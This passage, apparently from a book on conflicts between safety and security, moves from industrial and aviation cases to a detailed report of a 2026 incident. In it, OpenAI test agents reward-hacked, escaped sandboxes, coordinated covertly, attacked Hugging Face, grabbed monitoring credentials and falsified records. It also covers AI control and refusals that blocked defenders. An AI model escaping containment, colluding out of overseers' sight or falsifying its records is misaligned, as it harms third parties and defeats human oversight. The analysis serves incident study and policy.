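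The chemical plant from earlier shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the pressure in its reactor becomes dangerous once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Two protective layers stand between high pressure and an explosion. One is an automatic shutdown that cuts off the feed, and the other is a computer-controlled valve that vents the gas to a treatment unit. Each fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. The expected number of accidents a year is

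$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000 years, which most people would accept.

Now suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an intruder gets into the control network, drives up the pressure and disables both layers. The intruder's success in one step does not leave the others to chance, so there is nothing to multiply. The total becomes

$$0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101$$

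which is about 100 times higher. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever a single cause can defeat every layer.

The safety team might make each layer ten times more reliable, at considerable expense. That would cut the accidental risk by a factor of 100, to 0.0000001 a year, but it would cut the total by only about 1%, from 0.00101 to 0.0010001. A much cheaper change would be to replace the computer-controlled valve with a spring-loaded one that opens under pressure and has no network connection. Even if the new valve also fails once in 100 demands, an intruder now needs it to fail by chance, so the attack contributes 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The total falls to 0.00002, about fifty times lower. A fault tree that includes only random failures would give the same risk for both valves.

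Safety engineers have known for decades that layers can fail together, for example when a fire destroys both or a technician calibrates both wrongly. They often allow for this by assuming that a certain share of failures affects both layers at once. If that share is a tenth, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the accident rate without an intruder is about 0.00011 a year. The intruder then makes the total about ten times higher instead of 100 times. The error is still large because the allowance covers shared failures but not an intruder who also raises the pressure while both layers are down.

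A harder objection is that nobody knows the chance of an attack. The plant can still calculate how small that chance would have to be before it stopped mattering. With the original two layers, attacks matter more than accidents if they succeed more often than once in 100,000 years. A security team may not know whether attacks would succeed once in 500 years or once in 5,000 years, but it would rarely promise a rate as low as once in 100,000 years.

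### Davis-Besse and Triton

In January 2003 Slammer, a worm that spread through Microsoft database software, got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, although nobody had aimed it at a power plant. According to the US nuclear regulator, NRC (2003), the infection increased data traffic on the site. For nearly five hours, it disabled a display that helps operators monitor the reactor's safety. The security news site OODA Loop (2003), summarising a SecurityFocus investigation, noted that staff believed a firewall protected the network, but a separate data line went around it.

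The company's information technology staff said they had dealt with the flaw that Slammer used, but the plant's own computer engineers reportedly never heard about it. This was a silo by the test applied earlier to the CIA and FBI. The worm affected two systems that operators use to follow pressure and temperature during an accident, but CBS News reported that neither formally counted as safety equipment. That August, the regulator, the NRC, warned the country's other reactor operators in *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003).

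The worm did no harm because the display had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect, and the reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in its steel lid. The hole was much more dangerous than the worm, and finding it was the job of the plant's own nuclear specialists.

The Triton attack of 2017 came closer to the calculation above. Attackers got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, separate computers dedicated to shutting the process down when a reading becomes dangerous. They wrote software to reprogram the controllers remotely, the first publicly known malware designed for such equipment. FireEye, the security firm that first described it, judged that the attackers were probably preparing to cause physical damage.

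In June 2017 one of the controllers shut down part of the plant. The people who examined it reportedly blamed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted. In August more controllers tripped, and this time investigators found the malware. The attackers seem to have triggered the shutdown by mistake. Each controller runs its program on several processors and stops the plant if their results disagree, so a check that engineers had designed for random faults exposed the attack.

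It is easy to be too hard on whoever blamed a mechanical fault in June. Controllers do break, and nobody had publicly reported an attack on one. But the mistake left the attackers inside the plant for about two more months. If the examiners had thought of a safety controller as something a person might attack, they would have had a reason to compare its program with the original. (Designers of modern weapon systems, which also depend on software, have the same reason.)

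### The cockpit door

At Davis-Besse and in Saudi Arabia, engineers left out a cause of failure. The reinforced cockpit door shows how protection against one danger can create another. This account comes mainly from *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by the French air accident investigators, the BEA, on the crash of Germanwings flight 9525.

After the September 11 attacks, the US government gathered aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants into a rapid response team. They agreed that cockpit doors had to be strengthened immediately, and judged the added safety risks small compared with the risk of a hijacker getting in. International rules soon required large passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that resist bullets, grenade fragments and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock from their seat.

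The designers of the Airbus A320's cockpit door did allow for a pilot who collapses. Normally, a crew member outside enters a code, a buzzer sounds in the cockpit and a pilot opens the door. If nobody responds, the crew member can enter an emergency code, which sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds and then unlocks the door for five seconds. In case a hijacker gets the emergency code, a pilot can override it by moving a switch to LOCK. This disables the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot can repeat it indefinitely.

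On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit shortly after the aircraft reached cruising altitude. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. About four minutes later somebody outside sounded the buzzer, and people then called on the interphone, knocked and finally struck the door violently. The recorder picked up the co-pilot's breathing almost until the aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. On the outbound flight that morning, the co-pilot had briefly selected 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit.

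The BEA concluded that the people responsible for the new cockpit doors had assumed that any attacker would be outside, and had not fully considered a threat from inside. The safety analysis covered a pilot who could not respond and the security analysis covered an intruder, but neither covered a conscious pilot who meant to crash.

This danger was not new. The BEA found five crashes between 1982 and 1999 that a pilot had caused deliberately, or for which investigators could not rule that out. One of them, an EgyptAir flight in 1999, killed 217 people. A closer precedent came in November 2013, after the new doors were introduced. The captain of a Mozambican airliner, alone in the cockpit, flew it into the ground while someone knocked on the door, killing 33 people.

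Lack of contact between fields cannot fully explain the omission. The rapid response team included pilots and airlines, who must have known about at least some of these crashes. They were working quickly, just after the attacks, and were understandably thinking mainly about hijackers.

The doors may also have been the right choice. Even after the crash, the BEA did not recommend changing them. It considered fingerprint locks, a key that a pilot would take when leaving, and moving the lavatory inside the secure area, and decided that each would either weaken security or cost more for little benefit. The two lock-out crashes killed 183 people, but nobody can count the hijackings the doors prevented. Some of those people might also have died anyway, since the EgyptAir captain got back into the cockpit and still could not save the aircraft.

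The co-pilot's doctors had a better chance to stop him. Two weeks before the crash, a private doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Neither this doctor nor the psychiatrist treating him told the airline or the aviation authorities. German doctors could go to prison for up to a year for breaking confidentiality, and the exception for imminent danger was vague. This was a silo too, since the airline could have grounded him if it had known. But confidentiality also protects patients, who may stop seeing a doctor if they expect to be reported. The BEA asked for clearer rules about when public safety should come first.

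### The second person in the cockpit

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European aviation safety regulator, EASA (2015), issued a temporary recommendation that whenever a pilot left the cockpit, another authorised person, usually a flight attendant, should join the remaining pilot, unless the airline had an equivalent safeguard. The attendant could open the door from inside, and the BEA thought that another person's presence might also deter a suicidal pilot. But it warned that pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them, and that letting more people into the cockpit might bring new security risks.

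That July an EASA task force supported the recommendation. Airlines in many countries had used the procedure for years, and neither EASA nor its American counterpart knew of any incident it had caused. German unions for pilots and flight attendants suggested dropping it. In July 2016 EASA left the decision to each airline. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, EASA asked airlines to consider how they screened pilots psychologically, how stable pilots' jobs were and whether troubled pilots could get help.

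The rule was a remedy for a safety hazard that a security measure had created, but it came to look like a security weakness itself, and German airlines abandoned it in 2017. According to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule*, their association argued that the rule meant opening the door more often and more obviously, which would make it easier for terrorists or criminals to force their way in. Swissinfo's *Swiss airline stops two-person cockpit rule* reports that Swiss, part of the Lufthansa group, gave the same reason when it dropped the rule that May.

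On 17 February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville fainted while the captain was in the lavatory. *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted* (Stambaugh, 2025) reports that 205 people were on board. The autopilot kept the aircraft stable until a pilot could take over again. According to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025), Lufthansa had once required a second person in the cockpit but dropped the rule after deciding that it did not help. The Spanish investigators disagreed and sent EASA a recommendation.

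EASA restored its original advice in May 2026. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) explains that countries such as the United States, China and Japan require two people in the cockpit, that some European airlines had kept the rule voluntarily, and that this experience had revealed no risk greater than that of a crew member being locked out. To address the security objection, it advises airlines to keep the door open as briefly as possible, and to choose attendants with more than a year's experience and train them for the task. The advice is still not compulsory, but an airline that does something else must show its national authority that the alternative is equally safe.

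There is little evidence behind all these decisions, because both lock-outs and attacks on open cockpit doors are extremely rare. A few years without an incident would look much the same whether the rule helped or did slight harm. In 2015 EASA was responding to a deliberate crash, but its stated aim in 2026 is to protect against a pilot collapsing, which the emergency code was supposed to cover.

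EASA did not commission a general study of how security measures affect safety until 2022, more than 20 years after the September 11 attacks. International Airport Review's *EASA appoints consortium to study security measures on aviation safety* (2022) called the project the first of its kind. The resulting report, EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, found that most effects were indirect. Cabin crew, for example, may have to search an aircraft for prohibited articles while checking its life jackets and seatbelts, with little time before departure. About three-quarters of the 27 crew members surveyed, a small sample that the researchers had chosen, disagreed that their training dealt effectively with conflicts between the two jobs. The researchers found no incident that such a conflict had caused.

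### Four relations between safety and security

In a 2015 survey of methods for industrial control systems, Siwar Kriaa and colleagues described four ways safety and security measures can relate to each other.

| Relation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | One measure works only if the other does | A safety controller prevents an explosion only if nobody has reprogrammed it |
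| Reinforcement | A measure for one purpose also serves the other | A search for prohibited articles also turns up missing life jackets |
| Conflict | A measure for one purpose weakens the other | The LOCK switch keeps out a hijacker and also the captain |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | A smoke detector in the cabin and a password on the airline's payroll |

Separate teams in effect treat all their measures as independent. They therefore miss causes when one measure depends on another, as at the Saudi plant, and create hazards when measures conflict. Overlooking measures that reinforce each other is less serious, but it wastes money because two teams can end up paying for the same check for missing equipment.

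The relation between two measures can change with the circumstances, so one row of the table may not describe a pair in every case. In 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight from New York to Las Vegas began talking incoherently about religion and then left the cockpit. The first officer had an off-duty captain brought in, and passengers restrained the first captain when he tried to get back through the door. The door protected the aircraft from one of its own pilots. It would count as reinforcement on that flight but as a conflict on flight 9525, so a team that gave it only one label would have been wrong about one of the two.

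Engineers have since developed methods that analyse accidental and deliberate causes together. The EASA project's fact sheet, *Research Study on the Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, makes the more modest proposal that safety and security certification remain distinct but be better coordinated where they meet. Coordination would help when one team's measures depend on the other's, because each team could ask the other what its measures rely on. Conflicts between measures are harder to resolve, because somebody has to decide which danger matters more.

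### Borrowed methods in AI

AI researchers have taken methods from safety engineering and cybersecurity. In a 2023 critique for the security firm Trail of Bits, safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that they often left out the conditions that make those methods valid. She blames this partly on silos between the communities and partly on practical knowledge that experienced safety and security people seldom write down.

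Khlaaf first criticizes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had recommended in 2020 as part of internal audits of AI systems. FMEA looks for faults in single components, but Khlaaf points out that software rarely fails that way. A programming error is present from the start and produces the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, so engineers have to change the design to remove it. Machine learning makes the problem worse because designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns.

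Khlaaf argues that threat scores, a method from cybersecurity, are a poor guide to the harm that an AI system itself might do to people, because they measure how serious a weakness is if somebody attacks the system. She also thinks that AI companies misuse the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, red teaming tests whether an organisation notices a staged attack and responds. In AI, the term usually means trying to make a model produce harmful answers and then retraining it, which engineers would call stress testing. A company that has red-teamed its chatbot in the AI sense still does not know whether its staff would notice an intruder copying the model.

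Her point about random failure applies strongly to AI agents. Suppose that the chemical plant uses a second AI model to check the first one's actions, and that each model follows a planted instruction once in 100 times. An engineer used to valves might multiply these rates and expect both to fail together once in 10,000 times. But if the second model is a copy of the first, an instruction that works on one will probably work on the other, and the true figure could be close to one in 100. The engineer's calculation overlooks deliberate attack, as does a fault tree that leaves out the intruder.

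Other parts of her argument are weaker. FMEA is still useful without failure rates, for checking systematically what could go wrong with each part and who would notice. Khlaaf accepts that it has a place in a broader analysis and objects to relying on it alone. She recommends safety methods for harm that a system does and threat modelling for attacks on it, a division that fits the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits agents. An agent that has a password and receives a misleading instruction can be both the target of an attack and the source of harm, and threat modelling is a reasonable way to work out what it could reach.

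Silos probably also explain less than she suggests. Much of what she says AI researchers missed was in published engineering standards. In 2022 she and four co-authors published a hazard analysis for AI models that write code, adapted from the US military's system safety standard, so the knowledge was already reaching some AI researchers. She also gives another explanation, that treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended has let AI developers abdicate responsibility for safety. People who benefit from a loose definition of safety have a reason to keep it even after someone explains the strict one.

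*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled? Lessons Learned from Cybersecurity* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It compares AI safety with cybersecurity in six cases and argues that a better understanding of cybersecurity would greatly help people developing AI safety techniques. This is compatible with Khlaaf's view, because she objects to borrowing methods without understanding them.

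Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions under which an AI system should work, as car makers do when they approve a self-driving car for motorways in clear weather but not for city streets. Analysts would then list the hazards for each use and rank them by severity and probability. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. This approach is clearly better than a general test of the model for an agent in one chemical plant, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that millions of people use for purposes its makers never considered.

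The proposal also leaves unsolved the problem that made the older methods fail, which is estimating likelihood. One of her examples rates the likelihood of a language model giving biased answers as "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but the paper leaves how to estimate such figures to future research. An analyst at the chemical plant could use her template to describe the poisoned document, the altered stock records and the missing phosgene accurately, but would still have to guess the probability.

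## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the dispute between AI safety and cybersecurity

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The AI agents left the test environment and, without anybody directing them, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack and prove its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and switched off some of the safeguards used in its commercial products to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198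 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, a problem that Amodei and colleagues had listed ten years earlier as reward hacking. They escaped their sandboxes through previously unknown flaws in a service the sandboxes shared. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its code. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, while its released model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

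Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test scored them. Many could already produce the flag, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

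### Who knew what

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI staff's decisions comes from the company. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on the shared service asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May they had used this improvised message board to help one another reach the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw agents on the internet without permission. OpenAI's August technical report leaves out which team this was and what it did next.

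On 27 June a security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that its agents were using the message board and moving around the network through the shared service. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

A week later the agents were so active that the shared service crashed. On 5 July responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and, the next day, told the supplier. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what the agents' messages implied. The tests restarted on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board.

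Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and told Hugging Face, which recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

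### Silo, override or ignorance

The test used earlier on the Challenger launch and the September 11 attacks gives several different answers here.

| When | Information | Who could have used it | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were exchanging notes and reaching the internet | Whoever could stop the training runs | OpenAI has not explained | Silo or override |
| 27 June | Agents were using a message board to move around the network | Staff on call | They knew and let the run continue | Override |
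| 5 July | The findings of May and June | Leaders of the response | They did not know | Silo |
| 8 to 18 July | Agents were on the internet again and attacking Hugging Face | OpenAI's security staff | Nobody at OpenAI noticed | Ignorance |
| 16 to 20 July | The attackers were OpenAI's agents | Both companies | Each had part of the evidence | Silo |

It is hard to blame a silo for what happened on 27 June, because the people who received the alert understood much of it and still decided not to stop the run. They may have thought that network scanning was normal in a hacking test, much as NASA's engineers came to see damaged seals as normal. They also did not know that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service the day before, which nobody discovered until 5 July.

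On 5 July the leaders of the response lacked information that colleagues already had, though it is less clear whether this was decisive. They treated the event as a break-in, so they closed the hole, changed the credentials and restarted the tests. That is a sensible response to an outside intruder, but these intruders were the company's own models, some of which had trained for weeks with a message board available. Someone who knew this would have had reason to expect the agents to look for another hole as soon as the tests restarted, and to ask why they kept looking.

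However, the staff on call on 27 June also knew about the message board and were not alarmed. Passing on the bare fact might have changed nothing unless it reached someone who understood what it meant, like the FBI analyst who saw at once the importance of a cable that several people at the CIA had opened and ignored. An alignment researcher, who studies how to make models pursue what their developers intend, might have been that person. This possibility is the best argument that separation between disciplines contributed to the intrusion.

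The gap between 27 June and 5 July probably did not come from a divide between disciplines, since both responses began with alerts from monitoring systems and security staff presumably handled both. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy describes the gap better than professional rivalry does, because nobody seems to have hidden anything.

In mid-July, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, partly because it had chosen not to run its monitoring software on these tests. The software reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software after the attack with this kind of behaviour in mind.

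The delay between 16 and 20 July did not affect Hugging Face, where the break-in had already ended, but OpenAI's agents were still running. On 19 July they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which the two companies might have prevented by comparing records on 17 July.

OpenAI cites both silos and judgement in its own explanation. It concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is now writing down which teams must respond and who may stop a run. The most severe alerts now go to researchers and security engineers together, which addresses the silo. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule makes an override harder, because the staff on call in June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, but it will work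 only if people follow it when a pause is expensive.

### Alignment or basic precautions

According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), the AI safety community largely saw the events as a crisis of alignment, while security practitioners largely saw a company that had skipped basic precautions.

The argument that the intrusion was an alignment failure rests on what the agents did after noticing that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it still needed a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI found that its training had sometimes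 rewarded agents for breaking into parts of their environment, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

*OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-founded the AI safety non-profit LawZero, as saying that models often break users' rules as they become more autonomous and better at strategy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was more reserved, telling Nolan that the models had followed the goal they were given in an unexpected way, with no sign of scheming or of misleading their users.

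Ó hÉigeartaigh drew this distinction on 22 July, before METR reported that agents had researched ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. The distinction therefore mostly holds, although the falsified entries would have misled anyone who relied on those records.

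Security practitioners criticized OpenAI more harshly than its models. Jake Williams, an adviser to the security research firm IANS, pointed out that OpenAI's security team knew its agents were exploiting the shared service and did not add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. He called this "nothing short of negligence" in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, had already said in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* that the recent incidents showed "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion".

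Some practitioners had also seen this kind of behavior before. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, said in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* that his team saw similar breakouts in 2019, when an early prototype got past a badly configured firewall on his co-founder's home network and began scanning other systems. Evan Peña of Armadin, another security start-up, described an agent that tried to break out of a virtual machine because the flag it was looking for might be on the system behind it. His team added guardrails and rules of engagement and worked to stop the agent from constantly looking for flags, some of which an AI safety researcher would call alignment work.

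OpenAI accepted both explanations, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarises the company's conclusion as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Everyone in the dispute has interests, though these don't make any of them wrong. A company under investigation may prefer to blame an unprecedented scientific problem than to be accused of carelessness, AI safety organisations attract support when alignment looks urgent, and several of the security executives sell the precautions that they accuse OpenAI of skipping.

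Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, present their position as a middle ground. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that the story is mainly about security, but they disagree with those who think thirty-year-old security methods are enough. They argue that companies need better "AI control", meaning methods that limit what an agent can do even if it is badly aligned, and they expect extra money to achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

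Kapoor and Narayanan share the AI safety community's sense of urgency, but they reject the assumption that an out-of-control agent is bound to be catastrophic. They prefer to defend against particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks that arise before a model's release.

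They find it reassuring that agents are misbehaving visibly while still far from causing serious harm, and that they are bad at covering their tracks. But this helps only if people act on the warning signs, which OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. Many AI safety researchers also expect models to learn to reason covertly, which would make monitoring less useful.

### What evidence would settle it

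The AI safety and cybersecurity sides are each right that their own remedy would have prevented the attack. Agents that kept to their task would not have attacked Hugging Face even from a leaky sandbox, and agents in a secure sandbox could not have reached it. Arguing about which failure was the real cause is therefore not very useful. Companies need to know which remedy will keep working as models improve, a question that evidence could help answer.

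The alignment reading would gain support if a model stopped looking for ways out after researchers removed the rewarded break-ins from its training. It would gain more if models with good alignment training stayed inside badly built sandboxes. The security reading would gain support if companies with strict isolation contained their agents for years while the agents kept trying to escape. Kapoor and Narayanan would look right if known controls worked at first but engineers had to keep replacing them.

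An OpenAI experiment supports both sides of the dispute. In ExploitGym tests, the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when researchers gave it the standing instructions and surrounding software of the commercial ChatGPT. Security practitioners can point out that OpenAI left out a simple precaution, while alignment researchers can reply that the precaution worked by changing what the model tried to do. The precaution was also imperfect, since a single agent can start a message board and, by a crude estimate, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack.

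Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, reported a simpler failure on 30 July. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the company reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which its Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. The prompt said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but an error in an outside contractor's test environment had left them connected. No model had to break out of the test environment, which fits the security interpretation. However, Claude Opus 4.7 continued after concluding that it had probably reached a real system.

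Kapoor and Narayanan also list, with the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. The institute does not sell models, so commercial pressure on AI companies is unlikely to explain every such incident. Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported breakouts too. These cases show that escapes are not limited to one company's training or network, but they cannot show whether training or networks need more attention.

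Evidence about control is mixed so far. When the agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The tool still worked that day, but engineers cannot rely on it if an agent can obtain its credentials. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents and had found several new weaknesses. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that control is an unsolved problem, but gives some reason to doubt their optimism about solving it in time.

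### Safety refusals and the defenders

Hugging Face's investigators ran into a different conflict between AI safety and security, because commercial AI models refuse many requests that appear to be for help with hacking. Rob T. Lee writes in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that the investigators gave leading models records of the attack and asked for help reconstructing it. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines.

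Lee helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for it accordingly. His account also depends on Hugging Face, whose team reviewed the paper, so it is not independent confirmation. But it agrees with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in which the company wrote that providers' guardrails had blocked requests containing real attack commands. The news summary *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

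The refusals hindered the defenders, but they did not cause the breach or stop the inquiry. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Hugging Face's own AI system for sorting alerts detected the intrusion, and the refusals came later, when the team was analysing the records. With GLM 5.2 the team did in hours what it said would usually take days. Running the model locally also avoided sending stolen credentials to another company. The refusals might have done more harm to a smaller organisation without machines that could run the model, or to one whose attacker was still inside its systems.

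Refusals designed to stop attackers also block people with a legitimate reason to use the model. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, points out that no leading provider offers genuine incident responders a way to verify themselves and get past the refusals. Such a scheme would help, but the provider would have to check identities quickly during an emergency, and attackers would apply as well. Lee thinks that a process for granting exceptions is no substitute for having a downloadable model tested and ready beforehand. The drawback of his solution is that attackers can download the same model.

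### Who investigates

On 28 July METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 earlier incidents at the major AI companies, including sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts to hide evidence. Investigators would ask which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause of the behaviour in the model's training and judge whether the company's fix would remove it.

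A full investigation would require unusual access and might take months. Researchers would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR suggests they could also retrain models without parts of the data to see what changes.

METR's study of the Hugging Face attack was much smaller. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. US Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the New York Times, complained in a letter that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" because it had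 not acted more drastically once researchers knew about the agents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The inquiries into the attack followed the usual division between AI safety and cybersecurity. METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour, while CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI had engaged to assist its lawyers, helped to validate the technical findings. METR's scope excluded the incidents during training and OpenAI's own response, so it did not examine why the May observation led to no action or why the June run continued. METR's proposal might not fix this, because most of its questions concern the model. By contrast, the French inquiry into the Germanwings crash examined the cockpit door, the co-pilot's doctors and the airline's rules in a single investigation, and so found a danger that separate analyses had missed.

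OpenAI nevertheless disclosed more than it had to, as Platformer pointed out. In the United States, state attorneys general and senators have been pressing the company to disclose more, and Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents then did.

### European law and the research exemption

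The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay and to protect the models and their infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI never did that with the research model that led the attack.

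The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, which on a plain reading covers the research model's ExploitGym runs. The exemption is reasonable in purpose, since scientists should not need a regulator's approval for every experiment, and lawmakers could assume that an unreleased model would stay in the laboratory. But companies often switch off safeguards at this stage, as OpenAI did, so the exemption covers models when they are least restrained.

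The European Commission, which enforces these rules, could still make two arguments for applying them. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and this test reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could answer that the phrase refers to tests a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, whereas it had tried to keep this one inside. The second argument is stronger and concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released and whose agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server. But the Commission would then be investigating the model that did less damage.

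## Nuclear and conventional weapons: joining safety, control and computer security

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to work out which teams must respond together when an event is both a safety and a security problem. American nuclear weapons specialists have worked on a similar question since the 1950s. A nuclear weapon could explode because of an accident, theft or unauthorized use. Protecting against one of these can interfere with protection against another, or stop the weapon working when its owners need it. The specialists have had large budgets and the attention of presidents, so their experience is a good test of what cooperation between separate fields can achieve.

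### Always and never

A country that relies on nuclear deterrence wants its weapons to work whenever its leaders properly order their use, since an enemy who doubted this might attack. It also wants them never to work at any other time. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which the political scientist Scott Sagan credits Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never dilemma". American leaders expected commanders to be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice on any day of the year, and Sagan thought they were asking for the impossible.

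The two demands conflict even in a very simple machine. Suppose a machine starts when a switch closes. The switch fails to close one time in 100 when someone wants it to, and it closes by itself in one accident out of 1,000. An engineer who adds a second, identical switch has to decide whether the machine should start when either switch closes or only when both do. If the switches fail independently, the results are as follows.

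| Arrangement | Fails when wanted | Starts in an accident |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two switches, either is enough | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Two switches, both must close | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In either arrangement, the second switch improves one column and worsens the other. Better switches would improve both, but they take time and money to develop and may be heavier.

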